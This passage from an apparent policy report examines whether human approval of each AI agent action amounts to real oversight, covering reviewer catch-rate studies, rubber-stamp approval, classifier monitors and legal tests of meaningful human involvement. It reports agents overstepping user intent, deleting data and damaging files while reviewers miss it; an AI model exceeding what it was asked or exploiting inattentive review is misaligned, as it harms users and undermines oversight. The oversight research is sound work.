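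If the test depends on whether people review each action in practice, it is more useful for choosing precautions than for classifying a system as a tool or an agent. Nobody buying a system or writing its contract can know whether its users will pay attention.

The remaining option is to classify each deployment, rather than each product, by how it is configured. This keeps the main advantage of the per-step test, since a person can still prevent each act, and an inspector can check the configuration. But a drafter would have to be much more specific than "a human reviews every action". A workable version might treat a deployment as a tool as long as settings that its users cannot change stop it from altering anything outside its own workspace, sending out information or committing anyone to pay until a person has seen that particular act and its expected effects and approved it.

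Under this wording, a coding assistant that reads files without asking can still be a tool, as long as its approval prompts can't be turned off for anything on the list. Codex with an AI reviewer is an agent if it can leave the sandbox without a person's approval. The purchasing assistant is also an agent if a person approves its plan once, because nobody sees the individual orders. A standing permission to run the tests makes the coding assistant an agent too, unless the sandbox stops the tests from reaching anything outside the workspace.

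The phrase "expected effects" would probably cause the most argument, because the text of a command would not be enough and someone would have to describe its effects accurately. A legislature would also have to decide who keeps the logs and for how long. If it wanted to regulate providers as well as deployers, it would need a separate rule based on design, such as a duty to give customers a way to lock the approval prompts on.

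## Do people who approve every action really check them?

Under the wording proposed above, a coding assistant is a tool only if a person has seen and approved each consequential act. Software can make the assistant wait until somebody presses a key, but it can't make that person read the command. If people commonly approve commands without really examining them, which is called rubber-stamp review, a regulator could use the per-step test to sort systems correctly by their settings and still learn very little about how safe they are.

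In 2026 several groups of researchers showed reviewers bad actions or bad code and counted how many the reviewers stopped. The results range from 14% to 60%, and much of the difference probably comes from the review conditions.

### One dangerous command

The largest of these experiments accompanied the decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. In August, Anthropic reported that it had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command could not run.

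The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, so adding human review of this quality would have raised the classifier's block rate by about half a percentage point.

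Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may reflect which testers were left, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early on.

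The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to working developers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to remove most of its prompts by default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also working in a throwaway environment with nothing of their own at risk, so some may have reasonably thought that a destructive command didn't matter much.

Earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, suggests that this makes a difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These workers had no stake or expertise in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that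 found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work, and three more studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. A developer guarding her own company's database would therefore probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. It is hard to say how many more, because professional testers on a coding task are already closer to her situation than Mechanical Turk workers predicting crime.

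The classifier's 89% should also be treated with some caution. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch such actions in real work. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August comparison was with an average user, so both statements can be true, and how much protection per-step review gives depends on how many users are careful.

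### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's approval rate is 97%, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it seems, because attentive users of a reliable assistant would also have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who checked every command and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of them.

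Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they aren't simply approving whatever appears. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject one because they would prefer a different approach. The rate also varies between products. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper about planning with coding agents, cites a deployment of another system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of plans. It adds that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone read a plan, and the same is true of rejection.

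Many users have also stopped some or all approval prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing permission for shell commands (text instructions to the computer). According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

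A session in Manual mode may therefore involve very little manual review, and a per-step test based only on the mode's name would wrongly classify many of these deployments as tools.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

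Unlike the experiment with testers, this evidence comes from real work, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the two modes because users chose their own. People working on live systems may have been more inclined to keep the prompts on. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in Manual mode, the harmful share in auto mode would look smaller even if both modes were equally safe. The figures are still evidence against the idea that approval prompts reliably prevent serious accidents, because a person was approving actions in every harmful session in the 6.3%.

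*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let every action run without a prompt. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear, as can happen with "npm test". These reports can't show how often review succeeds, because people don't report the accidents they prevent. They do show that some people who read the prompt still could not have known what they were approving.

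### Approving less and interrupting more

People can supervise a system without approving its steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how users of Claude Code change with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted Claude more often, from 5% of turns among people who had used it around ten times to about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

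Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving each action to monitoring Claude as it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, since such a rule would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The data support the claim that people change how they supervise, but it's less clear that they supervise well. Some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer stop Claude by answering "no" and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly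 ways to get better work out of the assistant. Interrupting is a much weaker defence against quick actions such as deletions.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses that build their own products on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, but in 67% of those in complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They suggest that people review a smaller share of actions in tasks with more steps, where the per-step test requires more review.

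People also supervise agents in ways other than approving each step. Dhanorkar and colleagues, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), found developers setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and checking the result afterwards. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, covers similar practices and concludes that each is necessary but has its own limits. A user who never approves a step might therefore still supervise an agent closely, but the per-step test does not count that supervision.

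### What developers say about themselves

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called manual approval exhausting, and another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

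Developers said they check some requests more carefully than others. 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. If they do, skimming the rest is a sensible use of limited attention, and they should do much better than 13.6% on a clearly dangerous command.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people review riskier actions only somewhat more closely than others. In its survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for reaching the internet or outside services, at 36%.

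Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who read an assistant's output carefully also check its commands.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts, in ways the adjustment missed,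 so these results don't show that warnings make people careless. Approving a familiar action quickly can also be reasonable. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that training on the risks of AI agents would be enough to make per-step review work.

### More work than reviewers can read

The surveys rely on respondents' memory and honesty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records from a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer.

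The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention to give and merely signed off on the extra work.

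Over the same period, automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people had stopped catching, or many of the earlier human reviews may never have caught much. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and maintenance problems, so the records are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but little more.

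After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. Reviewers had too much AI-written work to check, but they don't seem to have trusted it more than other work.

Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in public projects for AI research. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of those with detectable AI use than of the rest, by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those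 with no sign of AI.

Handing some of the review to AI doesn't necessarily relieve the human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up, although developers who already struggle may be the most likely to adopt it.

All of this concerns finished changes, which reviewers can read when they choose and return to later. Someone answering an approval prompt has to interrupt other work to predict what a command will do. That kind of review is unlikely to be more reliable under the same pressure.

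### When review works

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they refused those seven 60% of the time.

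The participants chose sensibly. Only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About two-thirds refused the other five actions, which included deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each action.

A third experiment tested how well people check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned everyone that passing those checks guaranteed little. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

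| | Anthropic | Yan, group approving every action | Dissanayake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry | 36 people with at least basic Python |
| What they had to catch | One dangerous command | Seven unrequested actions out of 18 | One hidden defect in a finished piece of code |
| What they saw | The text of the command | A plain description, with details such as the recipient or the amount | The code, which passed the supplied checks |
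| Share caught | 13.6% | 60% | 39% |

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did best. They read descriptions in ordinary language, made only 18 decisions, and saw unrequested actions often enough to stay alert. Dangerous commands are much rarer in real coding sessions and will become rarer as agents improve. Wu and colleagues cite psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning about industrial automation that the less often a system fails, the less practice its supervisors get at catching failures.

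Yan's other groups suggest that asking people for approval less often isn't enough. For 44 participants, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and sent only the other ten for review, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants refused 54% of the seven, no better than the group that saw every action. Fewer prompts might still help in a session with hundreds of them, but over a short day the filter only saved time.

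The remaining 35 participants wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 81% of the time they chose "ask". When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. The study was a simulation with no real money or data at stake, but it suggests that feeling in control is poor evidence that review is working.

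Confidence was no better a guide in the programming experiment. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, the rating was four or five out of five. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill also seemed to matter, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

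Participants were also more alert right after the agent had visibly failed. They caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, one correct result was enough to make people less alert again.

The effort required to reject an action also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Approval prompts have the same problem, because approving an action lets the work continue, while rejecting it usually requires the user to explain what to do instead.

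It may help if reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification themselves before receiving advice. In both groups, the rate of switching to a wrong answer on an AI's recommendation was below 10%. People looking at an approval prompt have rarely worked out beforehand which command they would have run. Plans may be easier to judge because users generally know what they want done, even if they don't know how to do it. In related work, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without a close look.

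Human involvement can also improve the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents performed better with a person reviewing and steering them than alone. The benefit probably comes largely from the person knowing what the task is for, which fits the reasons people give for interrupting Claude. These results are a good reason to keep people involved, but they don't show that reviewers will notice a rare harmful command, such as one that deletes the wrong folder.

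An engineer who reviews only three high-stakes changes a week has time to spend ten minutes on each, about as long as Dissanayake's participants spent on the tasks where they fixed the defect. At that rate, reviewing 300 commands would take her 50 hours.

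## What does the law count as real human review?

Lawmakers and regulators were dealing with rubber-stamp review long before software asked users to approve an AI's actions. Several laws restrict decisions made by machines alone. An organisation could avoid these laws by having an employee sign whatever the machine proposes, so regulators and courts have had to decide how much that employee must do. Most of their answers concern decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, so a developer who approves the deletion of a log file is usually outside these laws. But the same tests can be used to judge whether someone who pressed "approve" reviewed anything.

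### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts significant decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities read it as a ban (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

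The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, said in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018 that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. Otherwise, a single click by an employee would be enough to avoid the ban on "solely" automated decisions. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

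In 2019 the ICO, the UK regulator, suggested that organisations could detect the problem by looking for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The second condition matters because agreement alone proves little, as with Claude Code's approval rate. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. An employee who has to justify each refusal to her manager, but never an approval, may not be free to refuse in practice, even if she has the formal authority.

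The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court also worried about a gap in protection, because the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation but the lender might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

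SCHUFA complicates the per-step test. Even if a bank clerk looked at every application and was free to reject the score's advice, the score can still count as the decision if the clerk relied on it heavily enough. The Court set no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Agreement with the score can't be enough, because a clerk who works through each application may reach the same answers without drawing on the score at all. The bank's statistics would look the same for both clerks.

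The ruling also matters to companies that sell AI agents. If employers mostly follow the scores a recruitment assistant gives applicants, the company that calculates those scores may itself be making automated decisions, even though the employers' staff approve each rejection.

Enforcement has so far been easiest where no human took part. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions to block drivers' accounts. The decisions included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement from the French regulator that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million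 automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters story.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that employees reviewed some decisions to deactivate drivers for fraud. The court found the employees' role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which cases qualify.

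The new rules replaced and relaxed Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now take most significant decisions automatically if it provides safeguards. It must inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that human review therefore comes up at two points. Review before a decision can take that decision outside these rules, and review afterwards is one of the required safeguards.

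The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if nobody has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. An approval prompt provides that opportunity whether or not anybody reads it, so this test is close to the configuration reading of the per-step test. Parliament put both tests in one section, and the difference in wording suggests that "meaningful involvement" requires more than an opportunity to intervene.

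The ICO's current view of what it means is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March. ("ADM" is automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
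- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the human took part. In one example that the ICO accepts as meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

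Another ICO example bears on plan approval. A business decides which payment cards to accept, and its software accepts or rejects cards accordingly. The ICO says that the human made this decision and the system only applied it. But it also says that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, since that happens long before any decision about a particular person. The difference seems to be how much evaluation the human leaves to the machine. A recruiter who tells an assistant to reject applicants without a driving licence has arguably decided those cases in advance. If she tells it to reject weak applicants, the assistant still has to decide each case by judging who is weak.

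The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. Its advertising report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO will also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. One reason for the work, according to its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), is evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

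### California's three conditions

California defines human involvement more precisely than the GDPR or the UK Act. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes the three requirements for involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it and any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

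A reviewer must meet all of the requirements to count as "involved". A well-trained manager with full authority doesn't qualify without analysing the output, and a careful junior employee who spots a mistake doesn't qualify without the power to change the result.

An earlier draft of the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision. SHRM's *What is ADMT* explains that this meant technology whose output was a key factor in the decision. A credit score that a trained clerk considered alongside other evidence could have met that definition, much as a score can be a decision under SCHUFA. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism, and the final rules exclude the clerk's decision if she meets all three conditions.

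The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's notice on the final rules. Akin Gump's *New California regulations regarding employer use of automated decision-making technology* reports that businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

Littler's *California's automated decisionmaking technology regulations* already advises employers to consider redesigning their processes so that adequate human review keeps them outside the rules. Such review takes more work than adding an approval prompt. An employer that trains its reviewers and gives them time to analyse each case has done much of what the regulators wanted.

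### Review as a duty under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company generally cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer. A system counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, the European Commission says that human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the Annex III list.

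Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, and human review can matter a little there. A system must meet at least one of four conditions. Three of them cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, or do preparatory work. The remaining condition, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Software that looks for inconsistent marking by a teacher could qualify under this condition if the teacher rereads an essay before changing its mark, but not if the software changes the marks itself.

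The Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a system's task is narrow or preparatory. But a provider can't exempt a system from high-risk status "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A recruitment assistant that scores applicants therefore stays high-risk however carefully its users read the scores. The Commission would also assess linked agents together if their combined purpose is high-risk, so a company can't avoid that status by dividing the work among them.

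Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it makes recommendations.

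That is fairly weak protection against rubber-stamping, because being aware of a bias does not remove it, and a provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the article doesn't say so. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output.

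The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because if each reviewer misses one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer only checks that the first has approved the match, the pair will still miss one in five. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

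None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new dates given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Some systems already on the market by then will get a grace period.

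### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

American medical law offers a closer parallel to the per-step test, because it exempts some software on the ground that a professional can check it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate certain software that advises health professionals, because the Act does not class it as a medical device. The software must work with medical information, but not analyse medical images or signals, and must support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

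The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It now says it will not enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still expects the software or its labelling to explain, in terms the professional can follow, what information the software uses and how it reaches its recommendations. It also considers urgency, because a doctor who must act within minutes may have no time to check the reasoning.

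This condition is stricter than a simple power to refuse. A prompt such as "Increase the dose: approve or reject?" gives the doctor full control over the next step but no basis for independent review. The software would need to show the test results and clinical guideline behind its advice, so that she could compare them with what she knows about the patient. Many approval prompts would fail this condition because they show a command without explaining why the assistant chose it or what it will change.

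However, the exemption depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it doesn't turn the software into a medical device. Makers can therefore know that their software is exempt before they sell it, but the exemption doesn't show that anyone will check the recommendations.

### One hundred approvals

Suppose an employer's AI recruitment assistant proposes to reject 100 applicants. For each one, a recruiter sees a name, a score and two buttons. She approves all 100 rejections in ten minutes, about six seconds each, without opening any of the applications.

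| Element | Where it comes from | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to refuse | UK test for the intelligence services | Yes |
| Review before the decision takes effect | ICO draft | She had the chance in time, but did not use it |
| Authority to change the result | GDPR guidelines, ICO draft, California, AI Act | Yes, unless refusals count against her |
| Training to interpret the output | ICO draft, California, AI Act | The clicks don't show this |
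| Access to the basis for the recommendation | US clinical exemption | No, if the score comes without reasons |
| Consideration of other relevant information | GDPR guidelines, ICO draft, California | No |
| Analysis of the output | California | No |
| Real influence on the result | GDPR guidelines, ICO draft | Almost certainly not |

She meets the requirements that software and an organisation chart can satisfy, but not those that take time. The rejections would very probably count as solely automated under the GDPR and the UK Act, and as decisions without human involvement in California. Under the AI Act, the assistant would be high-risk whatever she did, though her clicking might be evidence that the employer had given her too little training or support.

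If a reviewer reads the first 20 job applications properly and clicks through the other 80, the ICO's approach gives different answers for the two groups. Judging review by what the reviewer actually does works better here than it would in a definition of an AI agent, where the same product would stop being a tool once its user got tired and rushed. A split result is less strange in data protection law because the ICO classifies individual decisions, each of which is a past event for which the employer is responsible.

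The employer could fix the process by showing her the application and the reasons for the score, letting her change the result without penalty, and giving her enough time. At five minutes per applicant, the 100 reviews would take more than eight hours. An employer in the UK might prefer to avoid that work by letting the assistant decide and providing the safeguards for automated decisions.

A developer who clicks through 100 commands would fall short on much the same points as the recruiter, although she probably understands the commands better than the recruiter understands the score. Article 22 and similar laws would rarely apply to her work, since running a test doesn't significantly affect anyone. But if one command runs a script that closes 500 customers' accounts, her click may be the only human involvement in 500 significant decisions.

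### What a regulator can prove

It is much easier to prove from records that no review took place than that one did. A log of 100 approvals in ten minutes, with no application opened, is strong evidence that the recruiter didn't consider the applications. If the log shows five minutes for each one, she may have read them carefully or been doing something else.

An approval rate of 100% is harder to interpret. If the assistant wrongly rejects one applicant in 20, and its errors are independent, the chance that a batch of 100 contains no error is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Her approvals almost certainly include mistakes in that case, although an attentive reviewer might also have missed them. If the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the batch has a 90% chance of containing no error, and even a perfect reviewer would usually approve everything. A regulator therefore needs an independent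 estimate of the error rate before it can infer much from her approvals. It could get one by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the rejected applications.

Better evidence would include what the screen showed, whether the reviewer opened the underlying documents, what reasons she gave, and how often she changed results that later proved wrong. Training records and performance targets would help show whether she was competent and had real authority. Claude Code's permission log can show that a person answered a prompt, which is enough to establish that they had a chance to refuse, but not that they analyzed the step.

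Some of the laws require records of this kind. The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, so missing evidence of review tends to count against them, as it did against Uber in Amsterdam. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, deployers will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also record who verified each match. But six months may be too short. The complaint that led to the Dutch fine reached the French regulator in 2020, and the decision came six years later.

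The ICO may soon say more about what agents should record. Logging was one of six themes in its recent call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The responses will inform the statutory code.

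## Can every step be approved and the whole still go wrong?

The legal tests for human review mostly apply to one decision at a time. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a person can approve every step and still get a bad result. Sometimes the reviewer misses a few harmful steps. In other cases the reviewer makes no obvious mistake, but steps that each look acceptable cause harm when combined. More careful review would help a lot with missed errors but much less with harmful combinations.

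### How missed errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step is harmful with probability p, and the reviewer catches a share c of the harmful ones. Any given step then does harm with probability p(1 − c). If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one harmful step gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n

The table uses p = 0.5%, or one harmful step in 200, as an illustration. The real rate depends on the agent, the task and what counts as harm. The catch rates come from the reviewer experiments described earlier: 13.6% for Anthropic's paid testers, 60% for people supervising a simulated day of errands, and 89% for auto mode's classifier.

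| Share of harmful steps caught | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 13.6% | 4% | 35% | 73% |
| 60% | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 89% | 0.5% | 5% | 15% |

Across 100 steps, review as poor as the testers' barely changes the risk. A reviewer who catches 89% of harmful steps reduces it a lot, but keeping it below 1% would require catching about 98%. Because the formula multiplies p by 1 − c, an assistant that proposes a tenth as many harmful steps reduces the risk exactly as much as a reviewer who catches 90% of the original number.

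The steps are probably not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on how language models carry out long tasks, reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers put more errors into the record of a model's previous work, the model's accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further. Larger models did no better. This result comes from models that answer without reasoning at length first, so it may not hold for current agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independence a useful starting assumption and not a confirmed law. It concludes that tasks tend either to go fine or to go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

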